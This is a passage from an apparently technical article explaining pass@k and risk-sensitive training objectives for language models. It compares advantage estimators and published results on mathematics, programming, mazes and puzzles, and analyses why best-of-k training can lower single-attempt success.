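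The weight explains why the model turns to harder tasks, but not why its attempts should become more varied. On a single pass-or-fail task, the best policy is the same for every k, as the previous section showed. Varied attempts help when the model cannot tell which kind of task it faces. Suppose method A solves 60% of a set of puzzles, method B solves the other 40%, and nothing in a puzzle reveals which one it needs. The best policy under pass@1 always uses A and succeeds 60% of the time, while choosing by coin toss succeeds only 50% of the time. With eight attempts, always using A still solves only 60% of the puzzles, because all eight attempts fail on the rest, while tossing a coin before each attempt solves 99.6%. Pass@8 training therefore keeps method B, which pass@1 training discards. Walder and Karkhanis credit Koyamada and colleagues with the general observation that a random, exploring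 policy is optimal when best-of-k is combined with an uncertain reward.

### How each attempt gets its credit

Training has to turn the score of a set into a weight for each attempt. Take the group from the first section, in which 2 of 16 attempts succeed and k is 8. The basic method of Walder and Karkhanis works as follows:

1. List every possible set of eight attempts.
2. Give a set a score of 1 if it contains a success and 0 otherwise.
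3. Give each attempt the average score of the sets it belongs to, and multiply all the results by k/n, here one half.

Every set that contains a successful attempt scores 1, so a successful attempt's average is 1. A failed attempt shares its set with seven of the other fifteen attempts. Of the 6,435 ways to choose those seven, 1,716 include neither success, so a failed attempt's average is 1 − 1,716/6,435, or 0.73. A failed attempt therefore earns almost three quarters of the reward of a successful one. Walder and Karkhanis describe this as a way to encourage exploration.

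The method still favours success, even though a failed attempt receives an average reward of 0.73. Adding the same amount to every attempt's reward has no effect on the average update, so only the gap between 0.73 and the 1 that a successful attempt receives matters. The version that Walder and Karkhanis use in their experiments subtracts from each set's score the score the set would have had without the attempt in question. A failed attempt adds nothing to any set, so it gets exactly 0. A successful attempt gets credit only from the sets in which the other seven attempts all fail, which is 53% of them. With graded scores, the same subtraction measures how far an attempt raises the best score of its set.

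*Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2025) starts from a simpler method and improves it twice. The first version splits the attempts into separate groups of k, gives each group its best score, and computes advantages between groups, as in group relative policy optimisation. Every attempt then receives its group's advantage. This is crude, because a failed attempt grouped with a success gets the same credit as the success, and 16 attempts make only two groups of eight.

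Their second version reuses attempts by drawing many random groups from the same pool. For each attempt, it adds up the advantages of all the groups it belongs to. In their tests, 32 attempts handled this way did about as well as 128 attempts split into separate groups.

The third version replaces the random draws with an exact count of all possible groups. Let F be the number of failures among the n attempts, and let R̄ be the average group score, which equals the standard pass@k estimate from the first section. The standard deviation of the group scores is σ = √(R̄(1 − R̄)), and the advantages are

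$$A_{\text{success}}=\frac{1-\bar R}{\sigma},\qquad A_{\text{failure}}=\frac{1}{\sigma}\left(1-\bar R-\frac{\binom{F-1}{k-1}}{\binom{n-1}{k-1}}\right)$$

In the example, R̄ is 0.77 and σ is 0.42, so each success gets 0.55 and each failure −0.08. Once fewer than k attempts fail, every group contains a success, all groups score the same, and the model learns nothing further from that problem.

### What later estimators changed

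An update can be noisy even when each attempt receives the right credit on average. Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026), in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*, found this weakness in the version that Walder and Karkhanis used. Its weights are never negative, so they do not average to zero within a group. The update makes the actions in every successful attempt more likely without making those in failed attempts less likely, and the nonzero average weight adds noise.

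Takashiro and colleagues subtract a further baseline. The result has a simple meaning: the average best score of sets that contain the attempt, minus the average best score of sets of the same size that exclude it. These differences sum to zero in every group. For the group with two successes in sixteen, the methods compare like this, leaving out the k/n factor:

| Method (k = 8) | Each success | Each failure |
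|---|---|---|
| Group relative policy optimisation (pass@1) | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| Walder and Karkhanis, basic | 1 | 0.73 |
| Walder and Karkhanis, as used in training | 0.53 | 0 |
| Chen, Qin and colleagues, exact | 0.55 | −0.08 |
| Takashiro and colleagues | 0.47 | −0.07 |

The last two rows have the same seven-to-one ratio. Takashiro and colleagues prove that, on pass-or-fail tasks, the exact formula of Chen, Qin and colleagues always points in the same direction as their own formula and differs only in scale.

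Takashiro and colleagues trained two models on mathematics with k = 2 and tested them with up to 256 attempts per problem. Compared with the method of Walder and Karkhanis, theirs improved average pass@256 over five benchmarks by 5.2% for one model and 2.4% for the other. By the end of training, estimated gradient noise was 77.4% lower for the smaller model, the only one on which they measured it. Ordinary pass@1 training remained competitive in tests with the fewest attempts per problem.

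The difference in scale matters once a model trains on many problems together. Thrampoulidis and colleagues show that, with many attempts per problem, the exact formula of Chen, Qin and colleagues maximises

$$\frac{2}{k}\arcsin\sqrt{\text{pass@}k}$$

instead of pass@k itself. This function always rises with pass@k, so on any one problem the best policy is unchanged. Across problems it is gentler. With k = 8, the true gradient of pass@k weights a problem with a success rate of 0.05 about 89 times as heavily as one with a success rate of 0.5. Under the arcsine version the ratio is about 12, by our calculation, and under ordinary group relative policy optimisation it is 2.3. The two best-known methods for "pass@k training" therefore differ considerably in how far they neglect problems that the model half knows. Thrampoulidis and colleagues also derive a version with negative weights for failures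 that follows the true gradient on average.

### More problems solved, fewer at the first attempt

Walder and Karkhanis trained two open models, Gemma2-9B and Llama3.1-8B, with 16 attempts per problem. In mathematics they used the training and test problems of a benchmark called MATH. In programming, the models trained on one collection of short exercises and took their test on another, and the training reward was the share of a program's tests that it passed. The third task was the easier public part of ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few example grids. Each result averages three runs, and the figures below are percentages on problems held out from training:

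| Task and model | pass@1, trained with k = 1 | pass@1, trained with k = 8 | pass@16, trained with k = 1 | pass@16, trained with k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Gemma | 22.2 | 20.7 | 42.6 | 48.4 |
| MATH, Llama | 51.2 | 48.6 | 56.8 | 61.9 |
| Programming, Gemma | 37.7 | 35.8 | 61.0 | 71.9 |
| Programming, Llama | 67.4 | 63.6 | 72.8 | 79.3 |
| ARC-AGI-1, Gemma | 2.0 | 26.7 | 8.2 | 44.5 |
| ARC-AGI-1, Llama | 3.3 | 29.7 | 8.0 | 43.1 |

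On mathematics and programming, training with k = 8 gained between 5 and 11 points at pass@16 and lost between 1.5 and 4 points at pass@1, for reasons the next section explains. Models trained with k = 2 or k = 4 fell in between. For both models and both subjects, k = 2 gave the highest pass@2 and k = 4 the highest pass@4. This is good evidence that the method optimises pass@k for the chosen k, and doesn't just make the model more random.

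Small differences in these results are unreliable. For any fixed model, each extra attempt should add less to average pass@k than the one before. Yet the Llama model trained on programming with k = 1 gained 0.07 points from its second attempt and 1.77 from the third and fourth together. The standard errors, about 0.8 points, are large enough to explain this.

The effect was much larger on the puzzles. When trained on pass@1, the Gemma model stopped improving after finding at least one correct solution to only 12% of the training puzzles. Training with the optimistic objective, at k = 8, raised this to 84%. It also improved single-attempt success on new puzzles, where one attempt by this model was more likely to succeed than at least one of 16 attempts by the model trained on pass@1.

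Two other remedies helped much less. With an entropy bonus, which rewards the model for keeping its choices spread out, the model solved 25% of the training puzzles and had a pass@1 of 4%, even though Walder and Karkhanis tried several strengths and reported the best. An earlier pass@k method by Tang and colleagues requires k to equal the number of attempts, here 16, which makes its estimates noisier. With that method, the model solved 22% of the training puzzles and had a pass@1 of 6%.

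Walder and Karkhanis think that better exploration unblocked the learning, and the gradient suggests how. While every puzzle has a success rate near zero, the weight is close to 8 on all of them, so pass@8 training takes a larger step in the same direction as pass@1 training. The directions differ once a few puzzles become easy. Pass@1 training keeps raising the success rate on these, whereas pass@8 training nearly ignores them and learns mostly from puzzles the model has solved once or twice. Some of the gain could still come from the larger step alone, which a run with k = 1 and a larger step size could test.

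### Mazes, puzzles and varied mistakes

Chen, Qin and colleagues tested a wider range of tasks, including mazes drawn in text and Enigmata, a collection of 36 kinds of logic puzzle. The table shows results for their exact formula as pass@1/pass@k, in percent. The mathematics figures are averages over four competition-level tests.

| Task and model | Untrained | Trained on pass@1 | Trained on pass@k |
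|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes, Qwen2.5-7B | – | 13.9 / 14.4 | 47.7 / 65.0 |
| Enigmata, Qwen2.5-7B | 4.7 / 10.1 | 12.9 / 21.3 | 17.9 / 29.8 |
| Enigmata, Qwen2.5-32B | 10.9 / 21.6 | 45.2 / 56.0 | 44.5 / 57.4 |
| Mathematics, Llama3.1-8B | 1.0 / 9.3 | 2.0 / 12.5 | 3.0 / 17.0 |
| Mathematics, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 24.6 / 54.9 | 28.8 / 57.6 | 29.0 / 60.9 |
| Picture problems, Seed1.5-VL-Small | 62.9 / 76.4 | 63.7 / 78.9 | 63.0 / 80.0 |

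Pass@k was higher after pass@k training in every row. Chen, Qin and colleagues conclude that the method does not harm pass@1, which is nearly right, because pass@1 rose in four rows and fell by 0.7 points in the other two. The gains were largest where the model began weakest, much as in the ARC-AGI-1 experiment. Pass@k training added only 1.4 points of pass@k for the 32-billion-parameter model, which pass@1 training had already improved a lot.

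In the first row, pass@1 training on mazes produced a narrowed model. Extra attempts raised its score by half a point, so its attempts at almost every maze must have either all succeeded or all failed. The results in this row also depend heavily on the estimator. All three pass@k estimators have the same target, but training reached 12.7 / 24.7 with groups cut from the pool, 16.8 / 26.7 with randomly drawn groups, and 47.7 / 65.0 with the exact formula. Part of that gap may be due to timing, since reward in the maze runs stays low for a while and then climbs steeply.

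In the mazes, Chen, Qin and colleagues also counted how many different answers appeared among the model's wrong attempts. This number stayed flat under pass@1 training, while under pass@k training the model learned to give a wider range of answers when it was unsure. On the puzzles, they tracked entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next words. Entropy fell to a low level under pass@1 training, but under pass@k training it stayed fairly high and began to rise after about 200 steps. In mathematics, Walder and Karkhanis also found that entropy was higher with larger k, as was the share of training problems solved at least once.

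In the mazes, training with k = 4, 8 and 16 eventually reached similarly high rewards, but larger values of k took longer. Their advantages are smaller, so each update changes the model less. Raising the learning rate fixed this. With a rate four times higher, k = 8 learned faster than k = 4 had at the original rate.

Chen, Qin and colleagues also tested whether the gains came from rewarding failures, since the early versions of pass@k training gave failed attempts credit for successes sampled alongside them. In ordinary pass@1 training, they counted a random 10%, 30% or 50% of failures as successes. Both pass@1 and pass@k got worse, more so as the share of false rewards grew. Entropy bonuses did not help much either. The strongest one made training collapse, and the weaker ones never matched pass@k training.

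Easy problems turned out to matter more. Pass@1 training gives the largest total push to problems that the model solves half the time, and it pushes equally on problems solved 90% and 10% of the time. Chen, Qin and colleagues report that pass@k training moves the peak to a success rate of 25%. With 32 attempts, their formula puts the peak there for k = 4 and at about 13% for k = 8. Above the peak, the push fades towards zero. When they made the push in pass@1 training fade in a similar way on easy problems, the reward kept climbing instead of levelling off. Removing easy problems abruptly only delayed the plateau. Moving the peak down to one success in 32 sped up early gains in pass@k but slowed those in pass@1.

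### Variety where failure is free

These results show models learning to vary their attempts, which is different from learning to like danger. The checker in the mazes, puzzles and mathematics problems returned pass or fail, so, as the previous section showed, no value of k can make a less reliable method the better choice on a single task. Pass@k training rewards an attempt that succeeds where the model's other attempts fail. A wrong turn in a text maze also does no harm beyond spoiling the attempt. The model therefore could not learn how to weigh possible success against possible damage, and its behaviour in these tests cannot show whether it would be willing to cause damage.

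Some of the learned behaviour carries over to other tasks. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that Chen, Qin and colleagues trained for pass@k also did better on KORBench, a reasoning test outside its training material. Its pass@k there was 63.5%, compared with 45.6% after pass@1 training, and its pass@1 was 10 points higher. A failed answer on KORBench is as harmless as one in a maze, so we can't tell from these scores whether such a model would vary its attempts as freely when one of them could delete a customer's files.

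A preference for spread could have arisen only in the programming experiment. Walder and Karkhanis rewarded the share of tests passed there, and with graded scores best-of-k can favour a program that passes everything or nothing over one that reliably passes most tests. Gemma's gain of 11 points at pass@16, the largest on mathematics or programming, is consistent with such a preference but equally consistent with greater variety. Pass rates alone are not enough to distinguish the two explanations. That would require comparing the distribution of individual programs' partial scores after training with k = 1 and with k = 8.

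## Why can best-of-k training lower single-attempt success?

Training for pass@8 usually raises pass@8, but in mathematics and programming it often lowers pass@1 by a few points. That matters when an agent gets only one attempt, or when nothing can check which of its eight attempts succeeded. On any single problem, whatever makes one attempt more likely to succeed also makes eight attempts more likely to include a success. The loss arises only across many problems, because the model uses the same parameters for all of them, and learning a hard problem can make the model worse at an easy one. Pass@k training also stops reinforcing correct answers to a problem long before the model solves it reliably.

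### How prompts interfere

Barakat and colleagues attribute the drop in single-attempt success to prompt interference, where a prompt is the text that poses a problem. An update that raises the success rate on one prompt can lower it on another, in which case the two prompts interfere negatively. A prompt's gradient is the direction of parameter change that raises its success rate fastest, and two prompts interfere negatively when their gradients are more than 90 degrees apart.

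Each prompt also has an agreement score, which compares its own direction with the direction that raises average pass@1:

$$a(x) = \langle \nabla p(x),\, \nabla J_1 \rangle$$

Here p(x) is the success rate on prompt x, J₁ is average pass@1, and the angle brackets are an inner product, which is negative when two directions oppose each other. Since pass@k training multiplies each prompt's gradient by k(1 − p)^(k−1), it follows that

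$$\langle \nabla J_k,\, \nabla J_1 \rangle = \mathbb{E}_x\left[k\,(1-p(x))^{k-1}\, a(x)\right]$$

When this weighted average is negative, a small step that raises pass@k lowers pass@1. For k = 1 all the weights are equal, and the average agreement score is the squared length of the pass@1 gradient, which is never negative. A conflict therefore requires some prompts with negative scores and enough extra weight on them. Pass@k puts more weight on prompts that the model rarely solves, so a large k can cause a conflict if those prompts have negative scores, but not if their scores are positive.

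### One hard prompt and two easy ones

Suppose a model uses method A with probability q and method B otherwise, regardless of the prompt. Of three prompts, A solves only the two easy ones and B solves only the hard one. At q = 0.9, average pass@1 is 0.633 and average pass@8 is 0.857. Raising q helps two prompts and hurts one, so the slope of average pass@1 with respect to q is (1 + 1 − 1)/3, or 1/3.

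| Prompt | Success rate | Slope in q | Agreement score | Weight at k = 8 | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each easy prompt | 0.9 | +1 | +1/3 | 0.0000008 | 0.0000003 |
| Hard prompt | 0.1 | −1 | −1/3 | 3.83 | −1.28 |

The weighted average is about −0.43, so the two objectives conflict. Pass@8 training lowers q. At q = 0.85, pass@8 has risen to 0.909 and pass@1 has fallen to 0.617. Training keeps lowering q until it reaches about 0.52, where pass@8 is 0.996 and pass@1 is 0.508.

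A larger k makes a conflict more likely if the disagreeing prompts are harder than the others. At q = 0.6, for example, the pass@1 gradient conflicts with the pass@3 gradient but not with the pass@2 gradient. Barakat and colleagues prove that under this condition the gradients always conflict once k is large enough, but they note that the condition may not hold in practice.

In the example, the conflict is permanent because the model cannot tell the prompts apart, but it can also be temporary. Barakat and colleagues work through a case with two prompts that look almost alike to a simple model, which solves one 86% of the time and the other 10%. A single pass@10 update raises average pass@10 from 0.83 to 0.95 but lowers average pass@1 from 0.48 to 0.46, because the direction that raises pass@10 fastest initially lowers success on the easy prompt. Yet this model could solve both prompts almost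 every time if it put enough weight on the small difference between them.

### Evidence from language models

To look for such conflicts, Barakat and colleagues first measured gradients without training anything. They took two open reasoning models, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 into Llama-8B and Qwen-7B, and drew 32 attempts at each of 2,000 MATH problems. They kept only the problems that a model solved very often or very rarely, which left 464 easy and 86 hard problems for the Llama model, and 627 easy and 29 hard ones for the Qwen model. Switching from equal weights to pass@k weights changed the average agreement score from +0.0028 to −0.0011 for the Llama model. For the Qwen model, the few hard problems outweighed the easy ones, and the average fell from +0.030 to −0.274.

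This was a stress test that used k = 32, left out problems of medium difficulty, and measured gradients only in the model's final layer. The estimates are also noisy for hard problems, where they matter most. A hard problem for the Qwen model had a success rate below 5%, which allows at most one success in 32 attempts, so its whole gradient came from a single answer.

A full training run is better evidence. Barakat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct for pass@8 on 2,000 MATH problems, adjusting only a small set of added parameters, and tested it on 500 other problems. They repeated this five times. The last column gives the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite.

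| Training step | pass@1 (%) | pass@8 (%) | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.1 | 83.8 | +0.03 |
| 125 | 69.8 | 84.5 | −0.07 |
| 250 | 69.2 | 85.0 | −0.15 |
| 375 | 68.5 | 85.0 | −0.13 |
| 500 | 67.7 | 85.5 | −0.25 |

Pass@1 fell as the gradients began to conflict, and the trade-off worsened over time. In the first 250 steps, pass@1 fell by 0.9 points while pass@8 rose by 1.2. In the next 250, pass@1 fell by 1.5 points while pass@8 rose by 0.4. There was no parallel run trained on pass@1, so some of the drop could have come from further training an already well-trained model on a small set of problems, regardless of k.

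The results on programming are weaker. Barakat and colleagues found that 5.6% of prompt pairs interfered negatively for a small Qwen model on one benchmark, and 23.3% did for Llama-3.1-8B on another. But in two of the five pairs that interfered most strongly for the Qwen model, it had solved both prompts in every sampled attempt. A success rate at its maximum has a gradient of zero, so the conflict measured in those pairs is probably sampling noise.

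### When the learning signal fades

Interference lowers success rates on easy problems, and pass@k training does little to raise them again. A model that solves a problem half the time already has a pass@8 of 0.996, so raising its single-attempt success rate to 0.9 would add less than 0.004 to pass@8. At a success rate of 0.7, the pass@8 gradient is less than 0.2% of the pass@1 gradient.

In a finite group of attempts, the training signal can disappear, so the remaining failures are no longer penalized. With k = 8 and 16 attempts, the exact formula of Chen, Qin and colleagues gives every attempt a signal of zero once nine succeed, and the version that Walder and Karkhanis used for training does so once ten succeed.

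A missing signal cannot lower a success rate by itself. But without that signal, training misses possible gains, and success rates on easy problems can fall far before training counteracts the decline. In the three-prompt example, the success rate on the easy prompts falls from 0.9 to about 0.52 before their effect on training balances that of the hard prompt.

Walder and Karkhanis compared models trained with k = 8 against models trained with k = 1, so the k = 8 models may have scored 1.5 to 4 points lower only because they improved less. The model in the table above ended below its own starting point, which a fading training signal alone cannot explain.

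### Large k first, then k = 1

If much of the loss in single-attempt success consists of gains that best-of-k training didn't make, a final stage of ordinary training should recover it. Walder and Karkhanis trained a model with k = 8 for 1,500 steps, then switched to k = 1. Pass@1 rose faster after the switch. The final model matched the pass@1 of a model trained with k = 1 throughout and had a higher pass@k for every larger k they tested.

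Chen, Qin and colleagues got similar results when they added pass@1 training after pass@k training. On logic puzzles, the second stage raised the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 17.9% to 30.8% at pass@1 and from 29.8% to 40.6% at pass@k. After pass@k training, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 44.5% at pass@1, 0.7 points below the 45.2% from pass@1 training alone. The second stage raised it to 46.8%. A model for picture problems also recovered its 0.7-point loss and gained a little more.

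The smaller model's large gain is uneven. Its pass@1 rose from 14% to 97% on cipher puzzles but fell from 14.1% to 10.6% on sequential puzzles. A second stage also adds training, so a fair comparison needs a pass@1 run of the same total length.

Even so, these results say something about the cause. In the three-prompt example, switching to k = 1 would push q up to 1, and the model would forget the hard prompt completely. The real models kept or improved their pass@k after the switch. Most of their problems were therefore not locked in permanent competition, and much of the missing pass@1 was there to be gained once successes on half-solved problems counted again. (A long enough final stage might still narrow the model, as pass@1 training often does.)

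### Mixing the objectives

Another remedy is to keep some pass@1 signal throughout training. One way is to train on the logarithm of the success rate, the mixture of pass@k objectives that *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes. This weights a prompt with success rate p by 1/p, which never drops below 1. *RL2ML* (2026) describes how to train on this objective with N attempts per prompt, by averaging the gradient terms of only the successful attempts and skipping the prompt if there are none. On average, the resulting gradient exactly matches that of the mixture's first N terms.

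For the three-prompt example, the best policy under each objective works out as follows:

| Objective | Best q | pass@1 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 1 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Equal parts pass@1 and pass@8 | 0.74 | 0.581 | 0.969 |
| Logarithm of p | 0.67 | 0.556 | 0.987 |
| pass@8 | 0.52 | 0.508 | 0.996 |

Compared with pure pass@8, the equal mixture loses less than three points of pass@8 and gains seven points of pass@1. Mixing cannot remove the competition in this example, but it avoids a large loss in pass@1 for the last few points of pass@8.

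Chen, Qin and colleagues tried a mixture that runs against this reasoning. They shifted weight from the pass@1 advantage to the pass@k advantage as the success rate on a problem rose, so the signal still faded on nearly solved problems. On logic puzzles, the mixture nevertheless beat plain pass@k training at both pass@1 and pass@8. The benefit seems to come from larger updates on hard problems, where pass@k advantages are small and learning is slow. They had also found that a fading signal on easy problems kept training from levelling off. Fading may therefore help while a model still has much to discover, but hurt once it can improve mainly by becoming more consistent. This would fit the success of the two-stage schedules.

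They also assigned objectives by entropy, using pass@1 training on the half of the problems where the model's outputs varied most and pass@k training on the other half. This beat either objective alone on both measures.

Barakat and colleagues suggest more direct remedies, which they have not tested: capping the pass@k weights, reducing the weight of prompts with negative agreement scores, or blocking any update that would lower pass@1. In the three-prompt example, blocking such updates would freeze the model at q = 0.9, but a large model's parameters can move in many more directions.

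### Pass@k on problems the model never solves

Easy problems can also interfere with learning hard ones. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *POPE*, collected mathematics problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct failed in all of 128 attempts. After ordinary training on 256 of these problems, the model had a pass@16 of 32.9% on them. Adding 256 easier problems to the training set lowered this to 23.8%. The easier problems supplied most of the successes, so they dominated the updates and progress on the hard ones stalled. In a smaller experiment with one hard problem, adding an unrelated easy problem slowed learning much more than adding a related, equally easy one.

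Pass@k training gives less weight to easy problems, but when Qu and colleagues tried it, larger values of k reduced both the number of hard problems the model solved within eight attempts and its average reward. They give two reasons. If the model never solves a problem, no value of k produces any reward to learn from. And when an attempt succeeds, their method also rewards the failed attempts alongside it, which narrows the gap between success and failure.

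The second reason depends heavily on the implementation. Qu and colleagues used the basic method of Walder and Karkhanis, with eight attempts per problem as their standard setting. If only one of the eight succeeds, each failure receives (k − 1)/7 of the success's reward, which is 14% at k = 2, 43% at k = 4 and 100% at k = 8. Their training algorithm then subtracts the group's average reward, so at k = 8 the group would provide no signal. Walder and Karkhanis warn that subtracting an average from these combined rewards biases the update, and they build the baseline into their own training version differently. The experiment is good evidence that pass@k training cannot produce a first success, but much weaker evidence that the objective itself slows learning after that.

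Qu and colleagues had more success with hints. They gave the model the opening of a written solution, if possible just long enough for the untrained model to succeed at least once, and trained on equal numbers of problems with and without the hint. The training set still included the 256 easier problems. Pass@16 on the hard problems, tested without hints, rose from 23.8% to 38.9%. Pass@1 on each of two mathematics competitions rose by about one point, which is too little to count as a gain but shows that a model can learn hard problems without losing single-attempt success. But the method requires a written solution to every hard problem.

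*Depth-Breadth Synergy in RLVR* (2025) gives hard problems extra attempts, in several stages, so that more of them produce successes, and it needs no solutions. This raised pass@k consistently, whereas giving every problem more attempts only sped up training and sometimes lowered pass@k. Because the method also shifts weight toward hard problems, it could cause the same interference.

### Why some models lost nothing

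Pass@k training sometimes produced a higher pass@1 than pass@1 training did. This happened on mazes, on ARC-AGI-1, and on logic puzzles with the smaller Qwen model. In these cases ordinary training had made little progress, with a pass@1 between 2% and 14%. A model at that level has few solved problems that training could disrupt, and it gains a lot from larger updates on hard ones.

The losses that Walder and Karkhanis report fit the same pattern. Training with k = 8 instead of k = 1 lowered single-attempt success by 1.6 points where k = 1 had reached 22%, by 2.0 points at 38%, 2.5 at 51% and 3.8 at 67%. With only two models and two subjects, the trend could be a coincidence, but both causes would produce it. The more problems a model already solves, the more of them get almost no weight under pass@8.

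The choice of estimator may also affect how much pass@1 falls. The formula of Chen, Qin and colleagues gives less weight to hard problems than the true pass@k gradient does, and so leaves more for problems of medium difficulty. This may be why their overall pass@1 fell by at most 0.7 points, although it fell by up to 2 points on individual kinds of puzzle. Takashiro and colleagues found that the estimators of Walder and Karkhanis can overestimate advantages. Some of the loss in pass@1 may therefore come from the estimator, in which case a better one would recover it at the same k.

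## What happens when training favours the best episodes?

Pass@k training often lowers a model's single-attempt success rate by a few points. That loss doesn't matter when the user needs one excellent result and can discard the other attempts, as when an engineer wants a faster program or a mathematician wants a tighter bound. Training for such jobs can rely almost entirely on the highest-scoring episodes, either by discarding every episode below a threshold or by weighting scores exponentially. Both methods have produced better solutions than ordinary training, but they can also narrow the search to one kind of solution too early.

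### Learning from the top fraction

Petersen and colleagues' 2019 formula search is an early example of strong drop-worst training. Their network writes formulas one symbol at a time, and an optimiser fits any constants to the data. Each formula gets a score between 0 and 1 that rises as its error falls. The update uses only the top-scoring fraction ε of each batch, with the threshold score as its baseline.

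Suppose ten formulas score 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.50, 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.15, and ε is 30%. The threshold is 0.80, so the top two formulas get weights of 0.15 and 0.10, the third gets 0, and the rest have no influence. Ordinary training with the batch mean of 0.55 as its baseline would also reinforce the formulas scoring 0.60 and 0.70. When mediocre formulas are common and excellent ones are rare, most of the ordinary update can go toward reinforcing the mediocre ones.

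Petersen and colleagues tested the method on 12 standard formulas, with 100 runs per formula and two million candidates per run. A run counted as a success only if it recovered the exact formula. The risk-seeking gradient succeeded in 83.6% of runs and the ordinary gradient in 46.7%, with the same network and search constraints. Eureqa, then the leading commercial program, succeeded in 73.9%. The gap between the two gradients varied widely by formula. For the sum of the first six powers of x, the risk-seeking gradient succeeded in every run and the ordinary gradient in 1%. Both gradients succeeded in nearly every run on some formulas, and both failed in every run on one.

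When the task was to recover the formula √x, the risk-seeking gradient ended training with a lower mean score over all candidates than the ordinary gradient, but its top fraction of candidates and its best formula scored higher. It recovered √x in 96% of runs, compared with 5% for the ordinary gradient.

### The exponential objective

A hard threshold ignores everything below it. A smoother alternative keeps every episode but lets its weight grow exponentially with its score:

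$$J_\beta = \frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta R}\right] \approx \mathbb{E}[R] + \frac{\beta}{2}\,\text{Var}(R)$$

The approximation holds for small β, and in it each unit of variance adds as much to the objective as β/2 units of average score. As β approaches zero, the objective approaches the mean score, and as β grows, it approaches the highest score the policy can get. Negative values of β penalise spread, and as β becomes more negative, the objective approaches the lowest score.

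The bold strategy from the first section, which scores 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise, has a value of 0.42 at β = 1, 0.54 at β = 2 and 0.64 at β = 3. The cautious strategy's value stays at 0.6, so the bold strategy has the higher value once β exceeds about 2.6.

This objective transforms the scores themselves, as expected utility does, whereas best-of-k and drop-worst belong to Yaari's family, which puts weights on sorted scores. The effect of β therefore depends on the units. If a checker marks out of 100 instead of 1, the same β acts as if it were 100 times larger.

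Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, built the objective into group relative policy optimisation and named the result RS-GRPO. Only the advantage changes:

$$A_i = \frac{1}{\beta}\left(\frac{e^{\beta r_i}}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_j e^{\beta r_j}} - 1\right)$$

With 2 successes in 16 attempts and β = 2, each success gets 1.55 and each failure −0.22, compared with 0.875 and −0.125 from simply subtracting the baseline. With 14 successes in 16, each success gets 0.06 and each failure −0.42, about half of what subtracting the baseline gives. The signal is smaller on easy problems but doesn't reach zero as long as some attempts fail, whereas the pass@8 estimators of the previous sections give no signal for a group with 14 successes.

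On pass-or-fail tasks the objective equals (1/β) log(1 + p(e^β − 1)), which rises with the success rate p, so the best policy on any one task is again the one that maximises pass@1. Across tasks, β = 2 weights a task with a success rate of 0.1 about four times as heavily as one with a rate of 0.9. For pass@4 the ratio was 729. As β grows, the ratio approaches 9, the same as for training on the logarithm of p. Even a large β therefore favours hard pass-or-fail tasks only mildly, although with graded scores the objective approaches the maximum score as β grows.

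### Escaping a good but inferior answer

Jiang and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a 100-armed bandit, a task where the agent picks one of 100 options and receives that option's fixed reward. One option pays 1.0, and another, the best in a separate group, pays 0.6. The policy starts out sharply concentrated on the 0.6 option, much as a pretrained language model favours familiar solutions. It stayed at 0.6 when trained on the mean or with β below 4, but reached 1.0 with β of 4 or more.

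A smaller bandit with three options shows why:

| Reward | Starting probability | Advantage under the mean | Advantage at β = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 2.80 |
| 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.11 | −0.01 |
| 0 | 0.19 | −0.49 | −0.12 |

Under the mean, the middle option is better than average and the policy picks it 80 times as often as the best one, so it gets most of the reinforcement. Because probabilities must sum to one, the middle option's growth outweighs the small push to the best option, and the best option becomes less likely. At β = 8 the baseline rises just above the middle option's score, and the best option becomes more likely. Jiang and colleagues prove more generally that a step of ordinary training can make the best action less likely, and that a large enough β always makes it more likely.

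*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) analyses a similar bandit in which a second response starts out twice as likely as the best one. Exact training on the mean can still eventually reach the best response and stay there, but only after passing through a policy that makes that response exponentially rarer. With finite batches, a response that rare would never be sampled, so training could not reinforce it.

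Raising β without limit doesn't help either. Jiang and colleagues prove that beyond some threshold, each step raises the best action's probability by less as β grows. In the three-option example, the best option's advantage rises to about 4.8 at β = 20, then falls to 2.0 at β = 50 and 1.0 at β = 100. By then nearly all the exponential weight is on the best option, so a larger β adds little emphasis, while the factor 1/β keeps shrinking the update. A larger learning rate could offset that shrinkage, but training could become unstable when a batch contains one lucky outlier.

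### RS-GRPO on mathematics

Jiang and colleagues trained five language models on mathematics problems and tested them on six benchmarks. The table shows average pass@1/pass@32, in percent, for four of the runs. DeepMath and DAPO are two sets of training problems.

| Model | Untrained | Trained on the mean | RS-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, DeepMath | 6.7 / 30.5 | 21.4 / 37.5 | 21.3 / 42.0 |
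| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DeepMath | 4.9 / 28.7 | 26.6 / 45.3 | 28.6 / 48.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO | 4.9 / 28.7 | 24.5 / 40.0 | 26.4 / 44.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 14.8 / 38.4 | 27.7 / 48.1 | 30.3 / 53.1 |

Pass@32 rose by three to five points in these runs, and pass@1 stayed level or rose. On the 7-billion-parameter model trained with DeepMath, the exact pass@k formula of Chen, Qin and colleagues scored lower than RS-GRPO on pass@1 (26.3) but higher on pass@32 (49.8). That fits the gentler weighting across tasks. Five of the six benchmarks have only 30 or 40 problems, so the smaller gaps could easily be due to chance.

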